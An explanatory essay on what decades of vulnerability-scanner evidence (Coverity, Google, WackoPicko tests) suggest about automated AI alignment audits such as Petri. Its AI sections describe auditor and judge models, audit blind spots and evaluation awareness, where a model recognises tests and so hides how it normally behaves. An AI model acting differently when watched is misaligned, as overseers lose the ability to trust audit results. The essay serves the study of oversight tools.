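# What the history of vulnerability scanning predicts about automated AI safety audits

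## How vulnerability scanners and automated AI audits work

A vulnerability scanner is a program that searches other software for security flaws. Companies and governments have used scanners for decades, and researchers have measured how often they are right and how much they miss. An automated AI audit similarly uses software, often another AI model, to put an AI model through many test situations and score what it does. These audits are only a few years old, but developers already cite them when they release a model, and some laws have begun to require them. The scanners' record suggests what may go wrong with the audits, but evidence from AI testing is needed to show whether it does.

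### Searching code and probing running systems

*Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. A typical example is a login form that inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by other commands can make the database return every user's password. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. Known flaws in widely used products usually get a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

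Static analysis means searching a program's code for flaws without running it. The tool applies rules, also called checkers or signatures, that each describe one kind of flaw. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a 2010 account by the developers of the commercial tool Coverity, gives a simple rule, "acquired locks must be released". A lock is a marker that one part of a program sets to stop other parts from changing the data it is using. If that part never removes the lock, the other parts may wait forever. The checker finds each place where the code sets a lock, follows the routes the program could take from there, and looks for the instruction that removes the lock. For example, a program might set a lock, try to open a file, and abandon the task if the file is missing. If the code removes the lock only when the file opens, the checker reports the route where the file is missing.

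No tool can check code perfectly. *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978), which describes an early tool for checking C programs, explains why. Deciding whether a program will ever reach the instruction that shuts it down is equivalent to the halting problem, which mathematicians have proved has no general solution. Lint therefore assumes, among other things, that every function eventually hands control back to the code that called it. Johnson gives the example of a function that returns 3 in one case and otherwise calls a second function. Lint complains that the second route ends without returning a value. If the second function shuts the program down, this is a false alarm, because the program never reaches the end of that route. The same assumption makes lint miss code that sits after a shutdown and can never run.

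Coverity's developers took shortcuts on purpose. Their tool did not try to prove a program free of errors, and it could skip difficult code, sometimes whole files. They summed up the consequence as "No Check = No Bug". A tool can find only the kinds of error it has rules for, and only in code it has read, so a clean result applies only to those errors and that code.

A black-box scanner never sees the code. It probes a running system from outside and infers flaws from the responses. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, describe the website version as three modules:

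- The crawler starts from a few addresses, follows links, and lists the pages that it can reach and the places on them where a visitor can enter something.
- The attacker module sends each of those places inputs that are likely to trigger a particular kind of flaw. For SQL injection, it sends quotation marks and fragments of database commands.
- The analysis module examines the pages that come back. If one contains a database error message, the module may infer that the input reached the database unfiltered, and report an SQL injection.

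That inference can be wrong in either direction, since a secure site may show an error message for an unrelated reason and a vulnerable one may show none. The crawler matters at least as much. Doupé and colleagues observe that a scanner with a poor attack engine might miss a flaw, while one that cannot reach the flaw will surely miss it. Reaching a flaw may require logging in or submitting several forms in the right order. A naive crawler can also run indefinitely on some sites, for example by following a calendar's link from each day to the next.

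### Testing a model

Developers train a language model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so the model has no line of code that a rule about deception could match. Most automated tests of models therefore work like a black-box scanner. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried its auditing tool Petri on 14 models in 2025, it ran all the tests through a public interface.

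*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, from alignment audits (called "alignment evaluations" in the paper), which test whether it tends to deceive, sabotage or otherwise act against what its developers or users intend. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to tell a test from real use. It also connects the two kinds of test with a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

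In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers typically give the model a task with an outcome they can check, such as breaking into a practice computer, and count the successes. A genuine success demonstrates the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts. Testers therefore try to get the most out of a model, which is called elicitation. One step is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the finished model refused the tasks.

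An alignment audit needs a situation in which the model could misbehave. Building one by hand is slow because, as Anthropic explained when it released Petri, engineers have to set up an environment, write test cases and devise a way of scoring. Auditing tools give much of this work to two other models, an auditor and a judge. The researcher writes only a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario for the target, which is the model under test. It invents a user, writes the target's standing instructions, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. In Petri, the auditor and target exchange up to 30 turns by default, and the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach when the target resists. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, the judge then scores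 the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 built-in dimensions, with a written justification that cites particular messages. People then read the transcripts that look most worrying.

Automated audits assume that the target model believes the scenario is real. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, researchers can no longer see how it behaves in general, as Anthropic noted in May 2026. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), auditors that must build an environment from scratch can produce contrived or inconsistent scenes that reveal the test. For this reason, several newer tools start from recordings of real working sessions.

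### The parts side by side

Some AI testing tools are already called scanners. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them, including Garak, and found that they share a design. Each scanner is a collection of attacker-evaluator pairs. The attacker sends the target a prompt meant to provoke a bad response, and the evaluator decides whether the attack worked. Some evaluators only search the response for particular words, while others ask a language model to judge it. This design is about halfway between a website scanner and an alignment audit.

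| Job | Static analysis | Black-box scanner | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Alignment audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the thing to test | Reads code and follows its routes | Crawler lists pages and input fields | Testers build tasks and supply tools | Auditor generates scenarios from seeds |
| Describing what counts | Rule | Rule, with matching attack inputs | Definition of success for each task | Scoring rubric |
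| Deciding whether it happened | Match between route and rule | Analysis of responses | Check of the outcome | Judge's reading of the transcript |
| Typical reason for a miss | Unread code, or no rule | Unreached page, or a flaw with no visible sign | Weak elicitation | No seed for the situation, or evaluation awareness |

The parallel is looser in some places than the table suggests. A crawler and an auditor both determine what the rest of the tool can examine, but someone with a website's code can often work out how much of the site the crawler reached. Nobody can list every situation a language model might encounter, so an audit has no comparable measure of coverage.

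A scanner's rule either matches or doesn't, whereas an audit's rubric describes deception in ordinary words that the judge has to interpret. The judge can therefore, at least in principle, recognise a form of deception that nobody had spelled out. But its result is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose the score at which the audit flags a transcript. A lower threshold catches more bad transcripts but also flags more innocent ones.

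Static analysis is the oldest of these techniques. Johnson described lint in July 1978, but *What sparked lint?*, a recollection of the tool's origins, says Barbara Ryder had written a program that criticised FORTRAN code before lint existed. In 1989 Dan Farmer began COPS, which checked a single computer from within. Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, calls it a very early vulnerability scanner and perhaps the earliest. In 1995 Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, which moved through a network and probed each machine that responded (Fisher, *A Look at SATAN*). It looked only for well-known problems and, according to *What SATAN Is* (1995), reported them without exploiting them. The network scanner Nessus appeared in 1998, and Coverity turned a research tool into a commercial product in 2002. Automated alignment audits arrived in 2025. *ANCHOR* (2026) traces them to the auditing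 agents of Marks and colleagues, which Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4, and to Petri and its companion Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. That year NIST was still gathering comments on a draft guide to automated testing of language models, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

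### Counting a tool's mistakes

A false positive is a reported flaw or behaviour that is not there, and a false negative is a real one that the tool does not report. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are true, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021) gives precision figures from a sample of hand-checked warnings about code quality. Five tools scored between 18% and 57%, and the sixth reached 86%, mostly with warnings about documentation.

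Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check each flaw the tool reports. Measuring recall requires also knowing which flaws the tool missed, and nobody has a complete list of those for a real program or model. Testers usually get around this by planting a known number of flaws and counting how many the tool finds.

The remaining quantity is the base rate, which is how common the flaw or behaviour is among the items examined. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 items, and 1% of them have the flaw. The tool catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

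| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of 575 reports, 80 are true, so the precision is about 14%. This surprises most people, because "80%" and "5%" suggest a fairly good tool.

Two different numbers describe the false reports in this example, and sources often confuse them. The false-positive rate is the share of *clean items* that the tool flags, which is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The share of *reports* that are false is 495 out of 575, or about 86%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 5% false-positive rate for a tool whose reports are wrong about six times in seven. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) defines both quantities correctly but later mixes them up. It describes a system in which about half the alarms are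 false as having "a 50% false alarm rate", although the rate by the paper's own definition is 1 in 100,000.

Now let the bad items be ten times rarer, 0.1% instead of 1%, and leave the tool as it is. It catches 8 of the 10 bad items and flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so precision falls to about 1.6%. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

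When the base rate $b$ is small, false positives outnumber true positives, and better recall barely raises precision. At the original base rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise precision to 62%.

Axelsson calculated how false alarms affect intrusion detection systems, which search a computer's activity records for break-ins. He assumed a million records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a system that caught every intrusion would have to raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He believed that with too many false alarms, the person on duty would soon ignore every alarm. Johnson had made much the same point two decades earlier about lint, whose warnings would "lose their credibility" if too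 few of them turned out to be real bugs.

A low base rate has the opposite effect on passing results, making them look like better evidence than they are. In the example, 9,425 items pass, and 99.8% of them are clean. But 99% of all the items were clean to begin with, so a pass raises the chance that an item is clean by only 0.8 percentage points.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model does the judging. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with models that label online content as breaking a platform's rules. If one item in a thousand breaks them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows more generally that an imperfect judge tends to overestimate how often rare outcomes occur and underestimate how often common ones do.

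Researchers can correct the overall count if they know the judge's error rates. They subtract the false-positive rate from the share of items flagged, then divide by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. In the example, (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives the true rate of 1%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, includes this kind of correction because its judge flags too much, but only as a check on the main results. Researchers have to measure the error rates first, usually on examples that people have labelled by hand, and the corrected total still does not identify which 80 of the 575 reports are true.

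In an alignment audit, the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. If it succeeds, bad transcripts will be more common in the audit than in ordinary use, so a judge with the same error rates would have lower precision in ordinary use than in the audit.

Each case, in software and in AI, raises two questions: how much could people justifiably conclude from what the tool reported and didn't report, and did they act as though they could conclude more? For software, we can answer these questions using measured error rates and what users did with the results. For AI, a similarity to an episode in software security is a reason to investigate, but only tests of AI models can settle whether the same thing happens.

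## Coverity and the cost of false alarms

In 1978 Johnson worried that programmers would stop believing lint if too many of its warnings were false. Coverity later depended on sales of the same kind of tool. Its founders were academics who assumed that their research software worked well enough and "needed only a pretty box". By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed the product. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes what had surprised the developers, much of which concerned how customers reacted to the tool's reports.

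Coverity's developers decided early on to find as many serious errors as possible with as few false reports as possible, which meant giving up soundness. A static analyser is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it checks for, so that a clean result amounts to a proof. To achieve this, it has to report all code that it cannot prove safe, which in a large program includes a lot of harmless code. Giving up soundness was controversial among researchers around 2000, but by 2010 most commercial tools did the same.

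The drawback was that the tool could not find bugs in code it did not check ("No Check = No Bug"), and it sometimes skipped code by accident as well as by design. Because of a mistake, an early research version ignored most uses of arrays for more than nine months. False alarms were visible from the first day, but gaps like this are easy to overlook because a missed bug produces no report. Some customers did test for misses by planting bugs before a trial or asking whether the tool could find one that had recently hurt them. Otherwise, a miss went unnoticed until somebody else found the flaw, as happened to Coverity in 2014 with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

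### How users lost trust

Coverity usually sold its product through a trial. A salesperson and an engineer visited the company, ran the tool on its code in the morning and presented the results in the afternoon. They had no time to pick out the best reports, and if the first three or so were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. A foolish false alarm did extra damage, because it embarrassed the employee who had argued for buying an expensive product.

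In the experience of Coverity's developers, a false positive rate above 30% easily led people to ignore the tool and real bugs to get lost among the false ones. For its "stable" checkers, the company aimed to keep the rate below 20%, which is a precision above 80%. It typically chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs when it couldn't do both. These thresholds are one vendor's judgement, and the developers themselves warned against drawing lessons from a single case, but they had watched a very large number of people use the tool.

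At first they expected better technology to solve the problem. They changed their minds because users also rejected true reports. In one trial the tool reported that the body of a loop could never run, and a programmer wrongly replied that a loop always runs at least once. Another insisted, also wrongly, that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array, and after a heated argument proposed that they agree to disagree.

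Most users were less stubborn than that, but they commonly labelled a report false if they did not understand it. This could start a cycle even without a false alarm. After labelling a confusing but true report false, a user would trust the tool a little less and give the next complicated report less attention before labelling it false too. Any false-positive figure based on users' labels may therefore include true reports that somebody misunderstood.

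Coverity responded by removing checks that worked. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but many users could not follow the explanation. The developers reasoned that users would have to repeat a complicated analysis in their heads before they believed its result. They instead used their most sophisticated methods to suppress false alarms, because users did not need to understand how that was done. In some respects the commercial product was less capable than the research system it came from.

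### Why customers resisted upgrades

One company ran version 2.4 of the tool and found about 2,400 errors. Over time its staff fixed about 1,200 of them. Then the company upgraded to version 3.6, and the count rose to 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone all the staff's work, and wanted to know why the tool had missed the new errors the first time if they were real.

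Managers who count defects want the count to fall, and may earn a bonus when it does, but a better tool makes it rise. Coverity's customers avoided this in several ways. Some never upgraded, which guaranteed apparent improvement. Some upgraded and then reverted to the old version. Others refused to upgrade before a release, when new findings would have been most useful. This was most common at companies that required a program to pass the tool's checks before release. An AI developer that must pass an audit before releasing a model would have a similar reason to avoid a stricter auditing tool, but only the record of such audits can show whether developers act on it.

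Users also wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after changing both their code and the version of the tool. They especially disliked losing errors that somebody had already inspected, even if the new version found many more. Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in results, which it called churn, below 5% per release. To do this, the developers banned randomness, although it offered simple solutions to many of their hardest problems, and avoided time limits on the analysis, because a check might finish on one run and not on the next. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) found the same complaint, called "new version new answer", in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, a review of 89 papers.

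The manager was not necessarily wrong. A rising count can mean that the tool finds more flaws, that it raises more false alarms, or both. Sometimes the upgrade is clearly at fault. Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams found in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* that a buggy Coverity update in August 2016 produced 3,085 alerts of one kind in Firefox's code, all of which disappeared 13 days later.

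A more systematic test suggests that newer versions can report more without getting better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, collected 20,000 cases from 1,116 C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the vulnerability fixed. They ran releases of CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, from 2021, 2024 and 2026. The newer releases flagged larger shares of both the vulnerable and the fixed cases, and the two shares rose almost equally. Every tool they tested scored between 0.495 and 0.526 on a measure where 0.5 means that a tool separates vulnerable from fixed code no better than chance.

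That result is limited because the researchers counted any alert in the affected files, whether or not it concerned the known flaw, and the CodeQL releases differed in how they read the code as well as in their rules. Tang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to upgrading alone. They also cite a test of 114 CodeQL versions in which 21 CVEs detected by one version were missed after a version change. Customers should evidently check an upgrade for lost detections as well as new ones.

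### What developers do with warnings

Coverity's account is a vendor's view of its customers. For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Brittany Johnson, Yoonki Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company, and watched most of them work with a tool. All 20 thought such tools were worth using. But 19 had trouble understanding the results, 17 complained about how hard the tools were to adjust, 15 about how badly the tools fitted into their work, and 14 about the output, a category that included false alarms. One developer described an earlier list of warnings, given without any context, as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Some said they could live with false alarms and long lists if the tool presented them better.

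Wadhams and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the papers they reviewed mentioned false alarms as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poor output. These counts do not show which problem makes people stop using a tool. The interviews are more informative about that, though they covered a small group who had all used static analysis before. Together, the review and the interviews support Coverity's view that false and confusing reports do much the same damage.

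In a 2019 study, Imtiaz and colleagues measured how often developers act on Coverity's warnings, which interviews can't show. They examined the records of five open-source projects that had used Coverity for at least five years: Linux, Firefox, the file-sharing system Samba, the media player Kodi and the virtual machine manager Ovirt-engine. They matched 39,495 alerts with the history of the code to see which ones disappeared because somebody had changed the affected file. Developers fixed between 27% and 49% of alerts, depending on the project, with a median of 37%.

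The fixes were small, typically two to seven lines in the affected file, but the median time to make them ranged from 36 days in Kodi to 245 days in Linux. Coverity's severity rating made little difference to how soon developers fixed an alert, except in Kodi, where they fixed the more severe alerts sooner.

The other 63% were not necessarily false alarms. Linux developers labelled only 4% of alerts as false positives and 5% as intentional, meaning the alert was correct but the programmer wanted the code that way. They left most alerts unlabelled. Ovirt-engine's developers labelled 44% as false positives, well above the level at which Coverity expected trouble, but still fixed 31%. So an ignored warning may be false, true but trivial, true but misunderstood, or unread, and the records often don't show which.

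### Warnings that people fixed

Google chose a definition that avoids this problem. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 account by the company's engineers, defines an "effective false positive" as any warning after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes true warnings that nobody understands, but excludes technically incorrect ones that lead someone to improve the code.

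The company arrived at this after three failed attempts to use FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. In 2006 it ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 it held a week-long review in which hundreds of engineers went through 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 640, or 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. In the third attempt, the company posted warnings as comments during code review, when colleagues check a proposed change. Google dropped this approach in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made users lose confidence in the tool.

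Google succeeded by setting strict limits on false alarms and showing warnings early. It put some checks into the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that code with the error would not build. It allowed no effective false positives from these checks, and its engineers first fixed every existing instance of the error in the company's code. Other checks appeared during code review, where Google allowed up to 10% of warnings to be effective false positives. Each of these warnings had "Not useful" and "Please fix" buttons. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser rose above 10%, the team switched it off until its developers had improved it.

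By January 2018 people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. These counts probably understate the share of warnings that achieve nothing, because someone who silently ignores a warning clicks neither button. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary, though it happened to satisfy developers.

The feedback also let Google clarify checks that people misunderstood instead of dropping them. About once a week, somebody complained that a particular check had miscounted the values passed to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmers had used others. The team rewrote the check's message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

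Google accepted less thorough checks in return for its low rate of complaints. The analyses in wide use there were simple, and none followed a problem across the whole program. The engineers acknowledged that the requirements for compiler checks excluded many serious problems, because no tool could detect them reliably enough or repair them automatically. Limiting false alarms therefore also means deciding which flaws to leave unreported.

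Facebook used more complex analysis, and found that timing could matter more than accuracy. It first ran its analyser, Infer, every night on all the code of its Android app. The team had reduced false positives to what it believed was under 20%. It checked the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers best placed to solve them, who fixed almost none. The team then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the results during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems.

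Facebook's engineers explained that a report about old code, if it reached the right person at all, forced them to drop their current task and remember a different one. During code review, they were already thinking about the code in question. The two sets of bugs also differed, which may be a second reason. Code that has been running for months has already survived testing and use, so its remaining bugs tend to matter less. A Google survey suggests the same pattern: developers considered 74% of the problems caught by the compiler to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the company's codebase. Facebook's comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but accuracy had not changed, so it is hard to see how it could explain an increase from almost nothing to 70%.

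### False alarms in 2026

Conventional tools still raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines an analyser that the Chinese company Tencent developed for its own use. The study took 433 alarms of the three most common kinds from the records of Tencent's advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 of them (76%) to be false. Many other records were excluded, often because part of the code was missing, and including them raised the share above 90%.

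By Coverity's rule of thumb, people should have abandoned this tool, but at Tencent they couldn't. The analyser examines every change, a developer has to look at every alarm, and a second person rechecks those the developer calls false. Five employees told the researchers that each check takes about ten minutes. At two checks each, the 328 false alarms would have taken about 109 hours, or roughly one hour for each of the 105 real bugs. A company may well consider that worthwhile. Coverity's 30% threshold applies when busy people are free to ignore the tool, and an organisation that pays people to check everything can tolerate far more false alarms. Facebook likewise accepted more false alarms about security and privacy flaws than about ordinary bugs.

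Compulsory review does not guarantee correct labels, though. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that reviewers had dismissed real bugs, but they had no independent list of bugs to check this against. Coverity's experience gives some reason for doubt, even with a second reader.

The share of false alarms also depends on how much filtering happens before the count. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) reports that 22% of a sample of 360 findings were false alarms, after the researchers had removed duplicates and findings outside the software that runs on the satellite.

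Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, studied why false alarms occur. They ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known vulnerability, and examined 500 false alarms from the ten rules that produced the most. Usually the code matched the rule's pattern, but something else made it harmless. In 37% of cases the program had already checked or cleaned the dangerous input, or some other constraint made an attack impossible. In 29% the code was a test or something else that attackers could not reach, and in 28% the tool had misjudged who could control the input or see the output. One of the ten rules, like the Coverity rule described earlier, looks for locks that a program never releases. In half of its 50 sampled alarms, the program did release the lock, in a block that runs even after an error.

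The researchers then added exceptions to the rules. The exceptions removed 82% of the false alarms the researchers had studied, but only 16% of all results from the same ten rules, because what makes code safe differs so much between projects. They also removed 7 of the 56 correct results.

Language models adapt better to each case, and Du and colleagues had several of them screen Tencent's alarms. The most accurate method combined a model with static analysis of the paths a program could take. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but also 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, which kept the most real bugs, a reviewer would have had about 110 alarms to read instead of 433, and about five in six would have been real. The reviewer would not have seen about 13 real bugs that Tencent's slower process had caught.

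## Scanners tested on planted and known flaws

Tencent's reviewers had already separated the real bugs from the false alarms, so the researchers who tried language models on those alarms could count how many real bugs each method missed. Researchers without reviewed alarms can plant flaws in their own program or run the tools on real software whose flaws are already public.

### WackoPicko

In 2010 Doupé and colleagues built WackoPicko, a working website where people can upload photos, comment on them and buy high-quality copies, and planted 16 vulnerabilities in it. They avoided the well-known practice sites because vendors might have tuned their scanners to them. The results mattered beyond the scanners' buyers because the payment card industry's security standard already required scans of this kind.

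Some of the flaws were routine. The guestbook did not filter comments, so an attacker could post a script that every later visitor's browser would run, a flaw called cross-site scripting (XSS). The administrators' page accepted "admin" as both username and password. The shopping cart accepted the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price reached zero. This is a logic flaw, a mistake in the site's design rather than in its code. Each use of the coupon looks like a normal request, so only someone who knows that a coupon should work once can see the problem.

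Doupé and colleagues tested eleven scanners, eight commercial and three open-source, in three configurations. In the first, a scanner received only the address of the start page. In the second, it also received a valid username and password or a recorded login. In the third, a researcher visited every vulnerable page, uploaded a picture, bought another and applied a coupon while the scanner recorded the traffic. The table counts the flaws that each scanner had found by the end of each configuration.

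| Scanner | Start page only | With a login | After the tour | False reports after the tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acunetix | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Webinspect | 5 | 5 | 6 | 297 |
| Burp | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| N-Stalker | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| AppScan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| w3af | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Paros | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hailstorm | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| NTOSpider | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Milescan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
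| Grendel-Scan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

No scanner found more than 6 of the 16 flaws, and all eleven together found only 8. A group of students with average security skills found 15. Price was a poor guide to how many flaws a scanner would find. Burp cost £125 and tied for the most, while AppScan cost at least $17,550 and found one fewer. Webinspect also tied for the most, but its user would have had to pick the true reports out of about 300 false ones. Many of the false reports arose because the scanner submitted a file name, the site displayed it back, and the scanner mistook this for the site leaking the locations of its files.

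### Reaching a page and recognising a flaw

One planted flaw shows the effect of reach almost in isolation. A form on each user's home page asked for a favourite colour and displayed the answer unfiltered, which made it vulnerable to XSS. The form used Flash, a format for interactive web content that the scanners handled badly. No scanner found the flaw from the start page or with a login. Six found it after the tour, so they had been able to recognise it but had not reached it before.

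Other scanners failed at tasks that people do easily. Burp and N-Stalker did not treat the guestbook's comment box as a place to enter text. w3af attacked one field at a time and left the other blank, so the site rejected every entry. In its default fast mode, which its vendor claimed caught 95% of vulnerabilities, Hailstorm put only filler text in the form. All four found the guestbook flaw with more help. Five scanners registered on the site, but only Hailstorm used an account to visit vulnerable pages that required a login.

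No scanner reported the remaining eight flaws in any configuration, even with the tour. They included the coupon, the administrators' password, and profile pages that anyone could open by changing a number in the address. In two cases a scanner carried out a successful attack without reporting it. NTOSpider logged in as "admin" with the password "admin", and Webinspect posted a photo comment containing a script that worked. Photo comments first went through a preview page that filtered them correctly, but the published comment was vulnerable. Doupé and colleagues think most scanners stopped testing the field after the preview to save time.

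Three scanners tried changing the number for the profile pages, and one of them, NTOSpider, happened to try a number that opened another user's profile. Nothing in the response marks such a page as private, so a scanner would have to determine which pages are supposed to require a login, and none of the eleven did. The photos for sale had a similar flaw, since anyone with the link to a high-quality copy could open it without paying. This was the only flaw the students missed.

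Better crawling would have found the favourite-colour form but not the coupon, because the tour had already included using one.

Reaching more of a website is still a research problem. *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) tested its new scanner, Hoyen, on several sites. On one of them, WackoPicko, Hoyen reached 11 pages, Burp reached 8, and an older research tool called Black-Widow reached 13. The paper attributes Black-Widow's lead to repeated scans of similar pages, so a page count can exaggerate how much of a site a scanner has covered. *SpiderSapien* (2026) measures coverage by how much of the site's own code runs during the scan, which is more informative. But collecting that figure requires access to the server, and people often use black-box scanners because they don't have that access.

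### Other tests of website scanners

WackoPicko is one invented site, and a different site might have produced different results. *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* (Khalil, 2018), a master's thesis from the University of Ottawa, reviews several other tests and repeats the WackoPicko one.

In one test that Khalil reviews, from 2010, Bau and colleagues ran eight commercial scanners on 2006 versions of Drupal, phpBB and WordPress, three widely used programs for running websites, whose flaws had since become public. The scanners were very good at finding information leaks and flaws in how login sessions were managed. They found about half of the XSS and SQL injection flaws, and very few flaws of two less familiar kinds. One of these was cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Bau and colleagues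 then built a vulnerable site of their own. They concluded that detection rates averaged below 50%, and saw the scanners struggle with Flash and similar technologies.

Also in 2010, Larry Suto, a security consultant, ran seven scanners on test websites that the scanners' vendors had put online. According to Dark Reading's *Test*, a news story about the results, the scanners missed nearly half of the vulnerabilities, even after Suto had adjusted them to the sites. The test should have been easy, because vendors have every chance to tune a scanner to their own site.

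Suto's ranking was almost the reverse of WackoPicko's. NTOSpider came first with a detection rate of 94% but had found only 3 of WackoPicko's 16 flaws. Acunetix (47%), Burp (36%) and Webinspect (33%) came last among the scanners that Suto had adjusted, and all three had tied for first on WackoPicko. These results show that a scanner's detection rate on one test site is a poor predictor of its rate on another. They don't show which scanner was better, because the two tests used different kinds of flaws and possibly different versions of the tools.

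Khalil tested five open-source scanners and a newer version of Burp. On WackoPicko, all six missed the same eight flaws that the eleven scanners tested earlier had missed. Burp found the other eight, but only after Khalil had configured it and guided it through the site. WackoPicko had been public for eight years by then, so any vendor could have tuned a scanner to it, but nothing in these results suggests that anyone had added checks for the eight missed flaws.

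Khalil also showed that a scanner could be guided to a feature and still miss the flaw in it. After a demonstration, Burp and the open-source scanner ZAP could upload pictures and confirm comments, but they still missed the flaws in both features. Five of the six scanners registered between 111 and 364 accounts each but never logged in to them. Khalil inferred that they had created the accounts by accident while sending data to every form they found.

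The thesis directly compares scanners' results on simple and realistic planted flaws. WAVSEP is a collection of 1,220 vulnerable test cases that are easy to crawl. ZAP found just under 80% of them, but only 7 of WackoPicko's 16 flaws. Most of the other scanners also did considerably better on WAVSEP. The WAVSEP score measures how well ZAP recognises common flaws once it has reached them, but a buyer who saw only that score could easily have mistaken it for a measure of how well ZAP tests a website.

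Settings also mattered. Skipfish, another open-source scanner, found 4% of the WAVSEP cases with its default settings and 62.6% after Khalil configured it. Suto had seen only moderate gains from adjusting most of his scanners. A published detection rate therefore also depends on how carefully the testers configured the scanner, and someone who runs it with default settings may get a much lower rate.

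### Static analysers on real flaws

Static analysers read the code directly, so they don't rely on a crawler, but tests on planted flaws can overstate their performance too. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner noted that many earlier evaluations reported detection rates of around 80%. These evaluations used synthetic test suites, which are collections of programs containing planted bugs. In one of them, the analyser Infer found 79% of the bugs across four categories.

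Lipp and colleagues suspected that the planted bugs were too easy to find, because they usually consist of a small change to one instruction. The effects of a real flaw can be more spread out. For example, a flaw in Libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, can make the program miscalculate the length of a piece of text. The damage occurs several lines later, when the program copies the text into a space that is too small. None of the six analysers in the study flagged the line with the miscalculation, although three flagged places where the damage could appear.

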